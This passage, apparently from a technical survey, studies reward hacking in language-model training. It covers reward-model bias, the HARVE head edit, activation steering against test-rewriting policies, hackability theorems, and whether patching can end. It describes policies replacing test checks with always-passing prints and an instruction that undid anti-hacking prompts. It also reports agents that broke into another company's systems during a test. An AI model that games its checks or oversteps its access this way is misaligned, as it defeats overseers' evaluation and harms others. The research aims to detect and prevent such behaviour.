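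Errors in people's choices help us estimate the size of the gaps between rewards. In an earlier example, three replies had true rewards of 0, 1 and 10 and proxy rewards of 0, 9 and 10. If people never made mistakes, their choices would reveal only the order of the replies, which is the same for both rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people prefer the second reply to the first 73% of the time if the gap is 1, as in the true reward, and 99.99% of the time if it is 9, as in the proxy. Telling a gap of 9 from a gap of 8 would take many thousands of comparisons, because people would choose the worse reply only once in several thousand.

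The conclusion about the best policy also holds only if the environment stays the same, since a step that was impossible in training may become possible later. Rewards that a program infers from demonstrations are even less reliable when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 2 and 2 have the same average as rewards of 10 and −6, so they explain the same behaviour. If the second outcome's probability rises to 90%, the averages become 2 and −4.4.

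### Errors that the Hessian cannot reveal

All these error estimates assume that the reward model can represent the true reward and that people's choices follow that reward. When either assumption fails, the reward model can be badly wrong even in a direction where its loss is sharply curved.

In the earlier example, the true reward for length was 0.5z − 0.1z². If we fit a reward model that is linear in z to 4,000 comparisons between replies with z = 0 and z = 1, its weight will be about 0.4, the true gap, with a standard error of 0.03. At z = 10 the model predicts a reward of 4 with a standard error of 0.3, but the true value is −5, about 28 standard errors away. If the model had a separate weight for z², we could detect the problem from a flat direction in its loss, because z and z² are equal at both 0 and 1.

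The standard error also fails to reveal a missing feature. If the reward model assigns identical features to a reply with correct figures and one with wrong figures, it predicts a reward difference of zero, and the formula √(dᵀH⁻¹d) gives that prediction a standard error of zero.

People's own biases cause errors that more data makes harder to detect. Suppose length has no true value, but people choose the longer reply in 60% of 4,000 comparisons where nothing else differs. The fitted weight is 0.41 with a standard error of 0.03, and a policy that adds five units of length gains about 2 in proxy reward and nothing in true reward. With 400,000 comparisons, the standard error would fall to 0.003 around the same wrong value, so pessimism would barely penalise the padding.

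Training several reward models and penalising replies on which they disagree has the same problem, because the models tend to disagree where the data are thin and agree on any bias the data contain. Ono and colleagues cite earlier work which found that policies still exploit misleading features that every model in the group rewards. In their own summarisation runs, training against three smaller reward models gave a lower win rate than ordinary training for all four policies, although it helped on AlpacaFarm.

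## Finding exploited directions inside a model and removing them

Researchers can't detect a bias in people's choices from the Hessian of the comparison loss, but they can look for one by collecting examples of an exploit and checking how a model's internal numbers change. If the changes lie along a few directions, those directions are a measured version of the hackable subspace. Researchers have looked for them in a reward model's features, in the updates to a policy's weights, and in a policy's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes text.

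### Pairs of sound and hacked answers

*HARVE* measures hacking directions in reward models using RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a hacked answer to the same question. The pairs cover 13 hacking patterns. Eight patterns (784 pairs) concern law and compliance. For these, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and sound answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to include one flaw, and three law students reviewed the pairs. Some hacked answers cite invented court cases, some leave out part of a legal test, and some drop words such as "likely" so that doubtful conclusions sound certain. These hacked answers are on average only 1% longer than the sound ones, so length should explain little of the difference in score. The other five patterns come from an earlier benchmark and include fluent answers to the wrong question.

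Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the sound answer higher than the flawed one in 68% to 84% of test pairs, but they were weak on different flaws. GRM-Llama-3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, ranked every pair correctly when the flaw was a reversed burden of proof, but only 21% of pairs when the flaw was missing caveats. On invented court cases, the smallest model ranked 34% of pairs correctly and a 1.8-billion-parameter model ranked 94%.

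### Editing the reward head

All eight reward models compute the score as w·h, where h comes from the last layer and w is the weights of the reward head. *HARVE* changes only w. For each model, it picks the three or four legal patterns that the model handles worst. Within each pattern, it takes the training pairs in which the hacked answer scores higher, averages the change in h from the sound answer to the hacked one, and scales the result to length 1. This gives one direction per pattern, based on an average of about nine pairs and sometimes only three.

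These directions overlap. A singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions ordered by size, gives a perpendicular set that spans the same subspace. With those directions as the columns of U, the new head is

w_new = w − α UUᵀw

where UUᵀw is the part of w inside the subspace and α sets how much of it to subtract.

Suppose there are two features, legal accuracy and legal style, with w = (1, 2). Inventing citations shifts an answer's features by (−0.6, 0.8), which raises the score by 1. With α = 1, the new head is (1.6, 1.2), and the same shift leaves the score unchanged. With α = 1.25, the head is (1.75, 1), and the shift lowers the score by 0.25. The α values chosen for the eight models ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, so every edited model penalises movement along its hacking directions.

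The edit works mainly on the targeted patterns, which were used to build it. On those patterns, it raised the average share of pairs ranked correctly from 62% to 86%. Fine-tuning the reward models on the same training pairs, mixed with five times as many ordinary comparisons, raised it to 70%. On the other patterns, the edit raised the average from 80% to 81%, with small declines for three models, while fine-tuning raised it to 82%. These averages come from the paper's results table. In the paper's text, the gain on the targeted patterns is 21 points, and all eight models improve on the other patterns.

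The edited models also gained about 5 points on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models. One model accounts for about half of that gain, and the team considered RM-Bench results when choosing α. Results also varied by subject. For GRM-Llama-3.2, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 32% to 64% on chat but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics.

The team did not train a policy on the edited reward models. Such a policy might exploit the reversed slope, because a linear head that penalises dropping caveats also rewards adding them. The benchmark already includes a pattern like this, in which legal disclaimers replace the answer.

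### What sets the measured directions apart

The score is linear in the last-layer features, so its Hessian with respect to them is zero and every direction is equally flat. The flatness conjecture therefore can't separate hacked features from sound ones here. *HARVE* removes three or four directions from each of its models, which have between 1,024 and 6,144 such features. This kind of patch removes the score's slope along those directions, but the Hessian stays at zero, so there are as many flat directions as before.

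The reward slopes more steeply along the measured directions than along most others. The cosine between w and a hacking direction averages 0.24, while a random direction in 3,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of magnitude about 0.02. Part of this slope arises because *HARVE* keeps only pairs in which the hacked answer scores higher. With all the training pairs included, the average cosine is −0.05. But for GRM-Llama-3.2 and missing caveats, the hacked answer scored higher in all 20 training pairs, so *HARVE* discarded none, and the cosine was still 0.33.

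A steep slope doesn't identify a hack by itself, because a reward model also needs steep slopes towards real improvements to rank pairs of answers correctly. People's judgements of which answer is sound distinguish hacks from real improvements.

*HARVE* also tested whether the hacking directions just reflect style. It compared the features of long sound answers with those of short ones to get a style direction, which had an average cosine of 0.40 with the hacking directions. Removing only the style direction lowered the share of targeted pairs ranked correctly by 0.8 percentage points. Removing only the part of each hacking direction left after taking out style raised the share by 5.3 points, and removing the full hacking directions raised it by 16.7.

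*HARVE* takes this as evidence that hacking comes from directions that interact. But a linear head adds up their contributions, and counting correctly ranked pairs can produce the same pattern without any interaction. Suppose a hacked answer gains 1.2 over the correct answer from style and 1.2 from another feature, and loses 0.4 for being wrong. Removing either gain leaves it ahead by 0.8, so the ranking doesn't change, but removing both puts it behind by 0.4 and reverses the ranking.

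### Weight updates that change direction

Deng and colleagues looked for hacking in the changes to a policy's weights. They used the mathematics prompts with a loophole, where gradient regularisation had only delayed the exploit. They applied a singular value decomposition to the change in each weight matrix since the start of training, then compared the leading output direction at step 20 with the one at step 80. The cosine between the two directions averaged about 0.8 in a clean run. In a hacking run, it was about 0.2 lower for nearly every type of matrix, and below 0.1 in some layers.

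Ordinary training reached a proxy reward of about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps, so one checkpoint comes before the policy's switch to the loophole and the other comes after it. The change in the direction of the updates shows that the policy began learning something different, but learning a new legitimate method might cause a similar change.

One remedy begins with a few steps of supervised training on clean examples. The method keeps the K leading output directions of the resulting weight change. During reinforcement learning, it discards the part of each gradient outside those directions and scales what remains in each direction by that direction's importance in the clean update. For a 2,000 by 2,000 weight matrix, K = 10 leaves 20,000 of the 4 million dimensions open to training.

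With K = 1, the proxy reward did not reach the hacking level within 400 steps. With K = 5 or K = 10, the policy did not start hacking until about step 200. After two passes through the data, the true reward was 0.51 for K = 1, 0.53 for K = 5 and 0.51 for K = 10, compared with zero for ordinary training.

Deng and colleagues say that the method "delays" hacking, and the timing supports that description. If their batch size counts replies, as is usual, two passes take about 190 steps. The two-pass scores for K = 5 and K = 10 would then come from just before those policies started hacking. Restricting the gradient could delay the exploit simply by slowing all learning. Projecting onto a random subspace of the same size would test this, but the paper does not report that comparison.

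In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards avoids the leading singular directions of the pretrained weights and moves through low-curvature subspaces. They compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer's query weights, the sets of changed weights had an overlap of 0.58, where 1 means identical sets and 0.43 is expected by chance. They study how training improves reasoning, and the evidence they list concerns singular directions and which weights change. If they are right about curvature, ordinary learning also moves the weights in flat directions, so flatness wouldn't distinguish a hacking run from a healthy one.

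*GCPO* (2026) instead links drops in validation accuracy to the leading directions. Brief rises in the overlap between updates and those directions often came before a drop. When the researchers deliberately increased the overlap, larger increases led to larger drops. This is only indirect evidence against the flatness conjecture, because validation accuracy can drop for reasons other than reward hacking.

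### A shortcut direction in the policy

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied policies that could cheat by rewriting the tests that graded them. They trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (3 billion) on programming problems, with a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and 3 more for passing every test.

From the first step, both policies tried to rewrite the tests, but their new tests still contained checks that their programs failed. After about 10 steps they mostly went back to solving the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models. Nobody had patched anything in between, so a policy that abandons a failed exploit can later find a different one that uses the same loophole.

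Wu and Tang traced the return of hacking to too little reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept producing honest solutions, but Llama-3.2 still went back to hacking. Hacking also returned sooner when they lowered the limit on how many correct attempts could contribute to each update from 50 to 10, out of 256 total attempts. They suggest that the honest phase taught the policies what a passing output looks like, but the experiments do not test this directly.

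They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. One sentence in each pair described taking an illegitimate shortcut, and the other described doing the task properly. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 of the pairs to get a shortcut direction, and the shortcut sentence scored higher along it in all 20 of the other pairs. A hacked programming attempt scored higher along this direction than a non-hacked one 97% of the time. Along directions for verbosity, formality and code style, the hacked attempt scored higher only 51% to 57% of the time, where 50% is chance. However, the hacked attempts all contained rewritten tests, and none of these comparison directions was built to detect test code. The shortcut direction may therefore distinguish hacked attempts from non-hacked ones less well when the exploits have less in common.

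Removing the positive part of this direction from the activations while the policy wrote its training attempts did not stop the hacking. Phi-4-mini's hack rate fell from 99.9% to 72%, and Llama-3.2's from 79% to 53%. Wu and Tang did better by using the direction to change the reward. If an attempt's shortcut score is z standard deviations above the average for its group, they multiply its reward by

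1 − α · σ(z)

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Attempts with below-average scores keep their full reward. With α = 2, the hack rate fell to 25% for Phi-4-mini and 15% for Llama-3.2. A penalty based on another language model's judgement, which needs no access to activations, brought it down to 32% and 24%.

With α = 2, the change that Wu and Tang call a discount is a penalty, because σ(z) is above 0.5 for any positive z, which makes the multiplier negative. With α = 1, the multiplier stays positive, so a hack still earns some reward, and Phi-4-mini's hack rate was 84%. As with the edits in *HARVE*, the method worked best when it reversed the incentive.

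### Capping one direction in a larger model

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks with deliberately wrong tests that an honest program could not pass. They labelled sentences in which the model planned a hack or declined to hack, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a hacking direction. They show how well this direction separates the groups only in a chart. The highest value along the direction in the stretch before an edit predicted a hack better than the average value did.

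This led them to cap the activation along the direction while the policy works. If the cap is −8, an activation of 3 moves to −8, while one of −10 stays where it is. In 60 attempts without a cap, the policy hacked 27% of the time. A cap of −8 reduced this to 3%, and a cap of −12 reduced it to zero. The policy solved 75% of the original, uncorrupted tasks without a cap, 77% with the cap of −8 and 72% with the cap of −12. A separately optimised vector, added to every activation, also reduced the hack rate to zero, with 82% of the original tasks solved. With so few attempts, a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 4%. Instructions against hacking reduced the rate to 2%, but one added sentence telling the policy to ignore such rules undid most of the reduction.

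The hacking direction reflects more than hacking. Sentences in which the policy declines to hack tend to come just before it submits its work, so steering away from hacking also steers it towards finishing. When Qwen3.5-27B wrote short stories, steering it towards hacking made characters lie more often. In a story about a warranty claim, the share of lies rose from 45% to 90% at the strongest steering setting.

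Meek and colleagues acknowledge that they act on a single direction rather than a richer subspace. Their results on tasks without code also suggest that one direction may not be enough. On those tasks, steering with the same direction cut hacking from 42% to 28%. A vector optimised with new wording cut hacking to 6%, but raised the share of degenerate answers from 4% to 11%.

### Comparing the subspaces

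Each method finds its directions in a different space, so the curvature that matters is that of a different function.

| Space | Source of the directions | Main result | Function to test for curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model features (*HARVE*) | Change from sound to hacked answers | Correct rankings on targeted patterns rise from 62% to 86% | Score as a function of features |
| Policy weights (Deng and colleagues) | Weight changes in clean training | Hacking comes later | Average proxy reward over weights |
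| Policy activations (Wu and Tang; Meek and colleagues) | Contrasting sentences | Hacking falls, in some tests to zero | Average proxy reward over shifts in activations |

*HARVE* finds changes that a reward model scores too highly, while the activation studies find what a policy computes when it hacks. Deng and colleagues find directions in which learning appears safe and treat everything outside them as suspect. None of these studies checks whether its directions match those in another space. Coordinates in a reward model and a policy have no shared meaning, so comparing the vectors directly would not help. A better test would be to steer the policy along its hacking direction and check whether its replies move along the reward model's hacking directions.

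### Measuring the missing curvature

None of the four hacking studies relates its directions to a Hessian. Testing for a link in a reward model would take little compute if the test used an earlier layer, where the score is generally curved. A researcher could move the features a small step backwards and forwards along a hacking direction, then compare those two scores with the score at the starting point. Scores of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, in order along the direction, would mean zero curvature, while 1.0, 1.5 and 1.6 would mean a curvature of −0.4 for a step of length 1. The same test on changes that make answers better would serve as a control. If the flatness conjecture is right, the curvature should be near zero for the hacks and clearly different from zero for the improvements.

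Meek and colleagues' results give a rough version of this test for activations. An honest program can't pass the corrupted tests, so the hack rate is close to the average proxy reward. Shifting the activations away from hacking by 0, 2 and 4 units gave hack rates of 27%, 3% and 2%. The rate therefore fell by about 12 percentage points per unit over the first two units and 0.5 over the next two. The proxy is strongly curved along this direction, at least over steps of this size, which counts against the flatness conjecture. But the curve has to level off as the rate approaches zero, and measuring the curvature at the policy's starting point would require smaller shifts.

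Deng and colleagues' task would allow the most complete test, because removing the loophole lets them compute the true reward. A researcher could save the policy just before it starts hacking and measure the slope and curvature of both the proxy and the true reward along the policy's next weight changes. Repeating this for a clean run would show whether hacking updates are flatter than ordinary ones. Comparing the two rewards would also test the corrected conjecture directly, by showing whether the true reward falls because its slope differs from the proxy's or because it curves downwards where the proxy does not.

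## What it would mean for exploits to be finite

Removing hacking directions brings us closer to the end of patching only if finitely many exploits remain. Whether the number is finite depends on what we count as one exploit, which could be a single output, a policy, a direction in some space, a kind of misbehaviour, or whatever one patch removes.

### Counting flattery

Suppose a judge gives an extra point to any reply that opens with a compliment, but readers find the compliments mildly annoying. For one prompt, there is a plain reply and a thousand copies of it that each add a differently worded compliment at the start.

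| What we count | Number of exploits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | Each wording is a separate reply |
| Policies | Infinitely many | A policy can flatter with any probability above zero |
| Independent directions | 1,000 or 1 | Each reply has its own probability, but all the compliments may raise the same feature |
| Kinds | 1 or several | Praise for the question and praise for the user may or may not count separately |
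| Patches | 1 to 1,000 | Developers can remove the bonus or block each wording |

The number of possible outputs is finite if replies have a maximum length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible replies to a prompt, so a developer could never check them one at a time. There are infinitely many policies, but a developer doesn't have to deal with them separately, because removing the bonus for flattery stops all of them from getting extra reward by flattering.

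The number of kinds of exploit depends on how finely we sort them. Wang and colleagues sort exploits into four levels by what the policy takes advantage of: surface features such as length or flattery, shortcuts that score as high as sound reasoning, the judge's biases, and the tools, tests or logs that produce the score. *HARVE* sorted flawed written answers alone into 13 patterns. Any list can be short if its categories are broad enough, so a short list isn't evidence that patching will end.

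The finiteness conjecture is about the number of patches, which depends on how much each patch covers. If developers block one wording a week, blocking a thousand will take about 19 years, and the policy may find more in the meantime.

### When two rewards are hackable

The best-known theorems on whether exploits exist count none of these things. Skalse and colleagues ask only whether at least one reversal exists in a given set of policies. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

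J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. Ties in reward don't count. When the boat in the boat race switches from racing to oscillating, the true reward falls but the proxy reward stays the same, so that switch alone does not make the pair hackable.

The theorems use two more terms. A reward is trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set earns the same amount. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies in the set in the same order.

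The earlier theorem about policies that can vary freely covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. By the other theorem, for any true reward and any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable with respect to the true reward but not equivalent to it.

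For example, suppose a policy can answer a prompt with an honest reply, a flattering one or nonsense. The true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 1 and 0. If the policy must always give the same reply, there are only three policies. The proxy gives the honest and flattering replies the same reward, but it never reverses the true order.

A policy can also choose its replies at random. One that is honest 80% of the time and writes nonsense otherwise earns 1.6 in true reward and 0.8 in proxy reward. One that always flatters earns 1 on both. The worse policy earns more proxy reward, so the pair is hackable. Small changes to a policy can also show this. Suppose a policy gives each reply a third of the time, and flattery then gains four percentage points, three from honesty and one from nonsense. The proxy reward rises by 0.01 and the true reward falls by 0.02.

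The proof of the open-set theorem relies on expected reward being linear in visit counts. The policies that tie with a given policy on the proxy form a flat surface, and so do those that tie with it on the true reward. If the two surfaces differ, some nearby policy scores higher on one reward and lower on the other. If they coincide, linearity implies that the two rewards agree on every tie, so they rank all policies either the same way or in exactly opposite ways. Skalse and colleagues also show that considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem, because those sets still contain open sets.

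The proof of the finite-set theorem constructs a proxy by gradually changing the true reward into its negative and stopping when two policies first tie. In the example, lowering the reward for honesty from 2 to 1 produces the proxy above. The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts, which is not enough. If there are only two policies and the true reward ranks one higher, a non-trivial proxy either ranks them the same way, which makes it equivalent, or the opposite way, which makes the two rewards hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the condition that the visit counts do not lie on one line, and shows that the rest of the proof then works. A developer still couldn't build such a proxy without knowing how the true reward ranks the policies.

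### Existence, discovery and harm

The open-set theorem does not apply directly to a language model because it requires adjusting every action probability separately, and a model with 7 billion weights can't do that for all the texts it might have to continue. But the earlier argument from gradients also works over a model's weights. An exploit therefore exists wherever the proxy and the true reward both have slopes and these point in different directions, as they do for almost any realistic proxy.

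Even when a proxy and a true reward are a hackable pair, training may never reach the exploit. In the example, suppose the policy starts by giving each reply a third of the time. The proxy scores the honest and flattering replies equally, so training on it makes both more frequent at the same rate until the nonsense reply disappears. The average true reward rises from 1 to 1.5 and never falls.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically, so it counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. In their example, a system learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They suggest future work should weight reversals by how likely they are to arise during training.

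The theorem places no minimum on the harm either. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proposes ignoring small reversals when a policy plans with an inaccurate model of its environment, and its reasoning also works for rewards. Suppose the expected proxy and true rewards differ by at most B for every policy. Then for any exploit,

true loss + proxy gain ≤ 2B

because the gap between the proxy and the true reward can only move from −B to B. If B is 0.05, no exploit costs more than 0.1, however many exploits there are. The difficulty is keeping B small for every policy. In the earlier example of a proxy that rewards length without limit, B is infinite.

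### Compressing values into a score

The argument for endless exploits has four premises. People value more things than any proxy measures. Evaluation is limited, while the number of things that can go wrong grows quickly as systems get more tools. Any limited amount of checking misses rare failures. Stronger optimisers keep finding whatever gaps remain.

Wang and colleagues state the first premise as the proxy compression hypothesis. Let z be everything that matters about a reply, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety. The true reward is f(z), but the evaluator computes C(z), which gives many different replies the same score. Training favours replies that score well without doing the task, because they are often easier to produce. When developers retrain the evaluator alongside the policy, the two can settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. The hypothesis concerns why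 exploits occur and doesn't prove that they never run out.

An exploit requires the proxy to rank some replies differently from the true reward, or to tie replies whose true rewards differ. Turning many values into one number is not enough, because f(z) is also one number. In Skalse and colleagues' example of a cleaning robot, whether the proxy misranks outcomes depends on the size of the values. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy counts the rooms that the robot cleans. Any two rooms are worth more than any one, so the proxy never reverses the true order, as long as the robot cannot act at random. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning the other two rooms scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the kitchen alone, but is worth only 2.5.

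A proxy can also leave out values without causing harm if they don't conflict with the ones it measures. If more accurate replies also tend to be clearer, training on accuracy will improve clarity too. Omissions become a problem when measured and unmeasured qualities compete, for example for space in a short reply. Skalse and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who found that leaving out features can make the true reward arbitrarily low, but only under conditions that include diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs.

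### Tools and the coverage of evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model this competition. A policy divides a limited amount of effort among N qualities, with diminishing returns for each. The designers value every quality, with weights w, but the evaluation measures only K of them, with weights r. The policy behaves as if its own weights were

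λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured quality

(1 − λ)w for an unmeasured quality

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, instead of the designers' aims, drives its behaviour.

Suppose there are two qualities, only one of them measured, and all the weights w and r are 1. Let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split of 100 units of effort is 50 and 50, which gives a value of 14.1. With λ = 0.5, the policy spends 80 on the measured quality and 20 on the other, and the value is 5% below that maximum. With λ = 0.9, it spends 99 and 1, and the value is 23% below the maximum.

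Wang and Huang's main theorem states that a loss of this kind is inevitable whenever K is smaller than N. They place no restriction on the form of the evaluation, but their proof assumes that the evaluation gives no weight to N − K of the qualities. An evaluator that reported only the sum of the two qualities in the example would have K = 1 and N = 2, yet the policy would divide its effort evenly. Wang and Huang object that a single overall score leaves most directions uncontrolled, but the designers' own objective in their model is also a single score. The theorem also fails if the unmeasured qualities were never worth any effort, because ignoring them then changes nothing.

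Their second result concerns systems that use tools. With T tools, they assume that

N ≥ T + αT(T − 1)/2

where α is the share of tool pairs that interact in ways that need checking. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than T², and each check costs at least some fixed amount, then K/N tends to zero.

If α = 0.1, the budget is five checks per tool, and N is no larger than the formula requires, coverage is complete up to 81 tools. It falls to 84% at 100 tools and 10% at 1,000, so under these assumptions the decline may not start until there are many tools.

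Both growth rates are debatable. Wang and Huang argue that α must be above zero because otherwise there would be no point in combining tools. But the share of interacting pairs could shrink as tools are added. If each tool interacts with ten others, there are 5T interacting pairs and 6T qualities, so five checks per tool cover 83% of the qualities however many tools there are. Wang and Huang also consider a budget that grows with T² unsustainable, but they give no figures for actual budgets. One general check, such as whether the system opened files it had no permission to use, might cover thousands of pairs.

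Even if coverage does tend to zero, the harm may not grow. Wang and Huang claim that it does and cite their main theorem as showing that distortion increases as coverage falls, but the theorem does not include this result. Their own model contains counterexamples. With one measured quality, all weights at 1, and λ at 0.5, the loss falls from 5% with two qualities in total to about 0.5% with a hundred, because the evaluation pulls only a little effort away from the other 99. With λ at 0.99, the loss instead rises from 29% to 80% over the same range, then returns to 29% with 10,000 qualities. Adding unmeasured qualities can therefore reduce or increase the loss, depending on how much of the designers' objective the policy has already adopted.

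Wang and Huang concede that N depends on how an analyst divides up quality, so K/N does too. They also note that effort spent on measured qualities can improve related unmeasured ones. Their result describes one lasting distortion under a fixed evaluation, not what happens over a series of patches.

### Rare failures

Nayebi's work supports the premise about rare failures. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how many messages rational agents must exchange before they agree on how good an outcome is. For two agents and one task, the number is at most proportional to

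D + 1/(ε²δ²)

where D is the number of possible states of the task, ε is the disagreement allowed and δ is the permitted chance of failing to agree. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000, so D dominates for any larger task. If each reply of up to 1,000 tokens counts as a state, D is around 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. But this is an upper limit, so it does not show that agreement must take that long. Nayebi's lower bound concerns growth in the number of tasks and agents.

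A later version of the work, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when D is large and the number of samples is finite, because the samples cover too few of the rare states with high losses. For example, if a system can face a million equally likely situations, 10,000 random checks leave about 99% of them unseen.

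A reward model can still be right about situations that nobody checked, since it generalises from the ones it was trained on. Training also makes any exploit it rewards more common. If a policy uses an exploit in one reply out of ten, the chance that a hundred randomly checked replies all lack it is about 3 in 100,000. An exploit can still stay hidden if people don't recognise it when they see it, or if the policy uses it rarely, and a rare exploit can have severe results. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on safety-critical cases instead of spreading it evenly, which requires knowing in advance which cases those are.

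### Stronger optimisers

Millidge thinks of the intended behaviour as a local optimum of the proxy, with hacks as better optima elsewhere. On this view, patches make the intended behaviour harder to leave, but some hacks still score better, so a policy can reach them if the search is strong enough.

Suppose an exploit occurs in one reply out of a million. A search through 1,000 replies has a 0.1% chance of finding it, while a search through 10 million will almost certainly find it. Whether discoveries continue depends on how many exploits there are at each level of rarity. If every thousandfold increase in search turns up ten more exploits, patching continues for as long as search keeps growing. If there are only ten in total, stronger search just finds them sooner. Millidge's argument does not distinguish between these cases.

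He also points out that a policy gets a score for every reply it tries, while a reward model learns what people want from a limited number of human judgements. Developers can train the reward model against the policy's latest hacks, but people still have to settle the ambiguous cases. Millidge expects such training to work for a while and then fail, though he allows that each human judgement may generalise further than each score.

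Longer tasks add to the risk because small errors accumulate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an exact limit for policies that plan with a model of their environment. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the model's transition probabilities are off by at most 0.001. Over an effective horizon of 30 steps, one policy cannot score more than 0.85 above another in the model and more than 0.85 below it in the real environment. Over 300 steps, both differences can be as large as 69. The largest possible reversal is therefore about 80 times as large when the task is ten times as long, although actual reversals may be much smaller.

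Millidge grants that the fundamental limits may be far away. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. By his account, the files needed for the task were missing, and the checker would accept a stolen answer as well as an honest one. Any reasonable judge would have recognised the break-in as wrong, but the scoring didn't take that into account. The failure was preventable, so it is weak evidence that exploits never run out.

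An endless series of exploits could also do limited harm. If each patch halved the largest remaining error in the proxy, the losses from successive exploits might be at most 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, for example, and would soon become negligible even if the exploits never ran out. But developers patch the exploits they find, which may not be the ones with the largest errors.

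## How many patches would be enough

Patching can end only if each patch does more than block the exploit that prompted it. One count of the patches needed uses flat directions, and another uses what developers learn from the true reward of each exploit. Both are finite, but they rest on assumptions that often fail in real systems.

### Patches that add curvature

Suppose the policy sits at a peak of the proxy, where the slope is zero and the Hessian H has no positive eigenvalues. A developer finds that the policy can drift along some direction v at no cost, and subtracts (c/2)(v·d)² from the proxy, where d is the step away from the peak and c is positive. The slope at the peak stays zero, and the Hessian becomes

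H − c·vvᵀ

Any direction d that is flat after the patch must satisfy

dᵀHd − c(v·d)² = 0

Neither term can be positive, so both are zero. Because H has no positive eigenvalues, dᵀHd = 0 implies Hd = 0. The flat directions after the patch are therefore the old ones perpendicular to v. If all the old ones were perpendicular to v, the patch removes none of them. Otherwise the null space loses exactly one dimension, because v·d = 0 is a single linear equation. A proxy with k flat directions needs at least k patches, and k are enough if each one removes a dimension.

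The condition on eigenvalues matters because a patch could otherwise create a flat direction. If the curvature along a unit vector v were 2, a patch with c = 2 would reduce it to zero.

Suppose a reply has coordinates x for tone, y for wrong figures, z for extra length and f for compliments, and the proxy is −x², which leaves y, z and f as three flat directions. The developer notices replies getting longer and more flattering together, and penalises z + f with c = 1. In the plane of z and f, the eigenvalues are now −2 and 0. The policy can still add length while dropping compliments, so a second patch penalises z alone, which changes the eigenvalues to about −2.6 and −0.4. A third patch penalises y and removes the last flat direction. If the second patch had penalised x + z + f instead, it would have removed no flat direction, because the remaining ones were perpendicular to it.

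This count includes directions that need no patch, such as most of the 15,683 in the toy boat race. The corrected conjecture gives a smaller count. If H_proxy − H_true has k nonzero eigenvalues, all positive, then k is the smallest number of patches that can make the two Hessians equal, given the right strengths. In the earlier example with tone, figures and length, two patches would be enough, with c = 2 for figures and c = 0.2 for length. The strengths also matter, since c = 0.02 for length would only give the slightly curved proxy from that example, which still peaks far too late.

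### When each exploit reveals its true value

People who examine an exploit also learn something about what they want. Suppose the true reward is w·φ, where φ is a list of d features that developers can measure and w is a list of d unknown weights. Each time the policy finds an exploit, people work out the exploit's true reward, and developers refit the proxy to score every exploit found so far correctly.

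Suppose a reply's true reward falls by 0.2 for every hundred extra words, rises by 1 for every correct fact and falls by 0.5 for every compliment. The first exploit has 400 extra words, one correct fact and no compliments, written (4, 1, 0), so its true reward is 0.2. The second exploit is (0, 1, 2), with a true reward of 0. Any linear proxy that fits both must give 0.2 to the reply (4, 2, 2), because its features are the sum of the first two. That is the reply's true reward, so the proxy can't overrate it. A third exploit must have features that no linear combination of the first two can produce, such as (10, 0, 0), with a true reward of −2. Fitting all three rewards determines all the proxy's weights.

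In general, the feature vector of each new exploit must be linearly independent of those of earlier exploits, and d dimensions allow at most d independent vectors. Once d exploits have been patched, the proxy equals the true reward, so no further exploit exists. A reward model with 4,096 features would need at most 4,096 patches.

People seldom know exact values. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that faces a series of tasks and gets a correction only when its behaviour falls short of the best by more than ε. The correction shows better behaviour but not how much better it is. Their program keeps an ellipsoid of rewards that are still possible and acts on the one at its centre. Each correction cuts the ellipsoid through the centre, and the program draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. The total number of mistakes is at most

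2d(d + 1) · log(4√d/ε)

With 10 features and ε = 0.01, this is about 1,570, compared with 10 exploits when people give exact values. Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case, the number of mistakes grows at least as fast as d log(1/ε) for every method.

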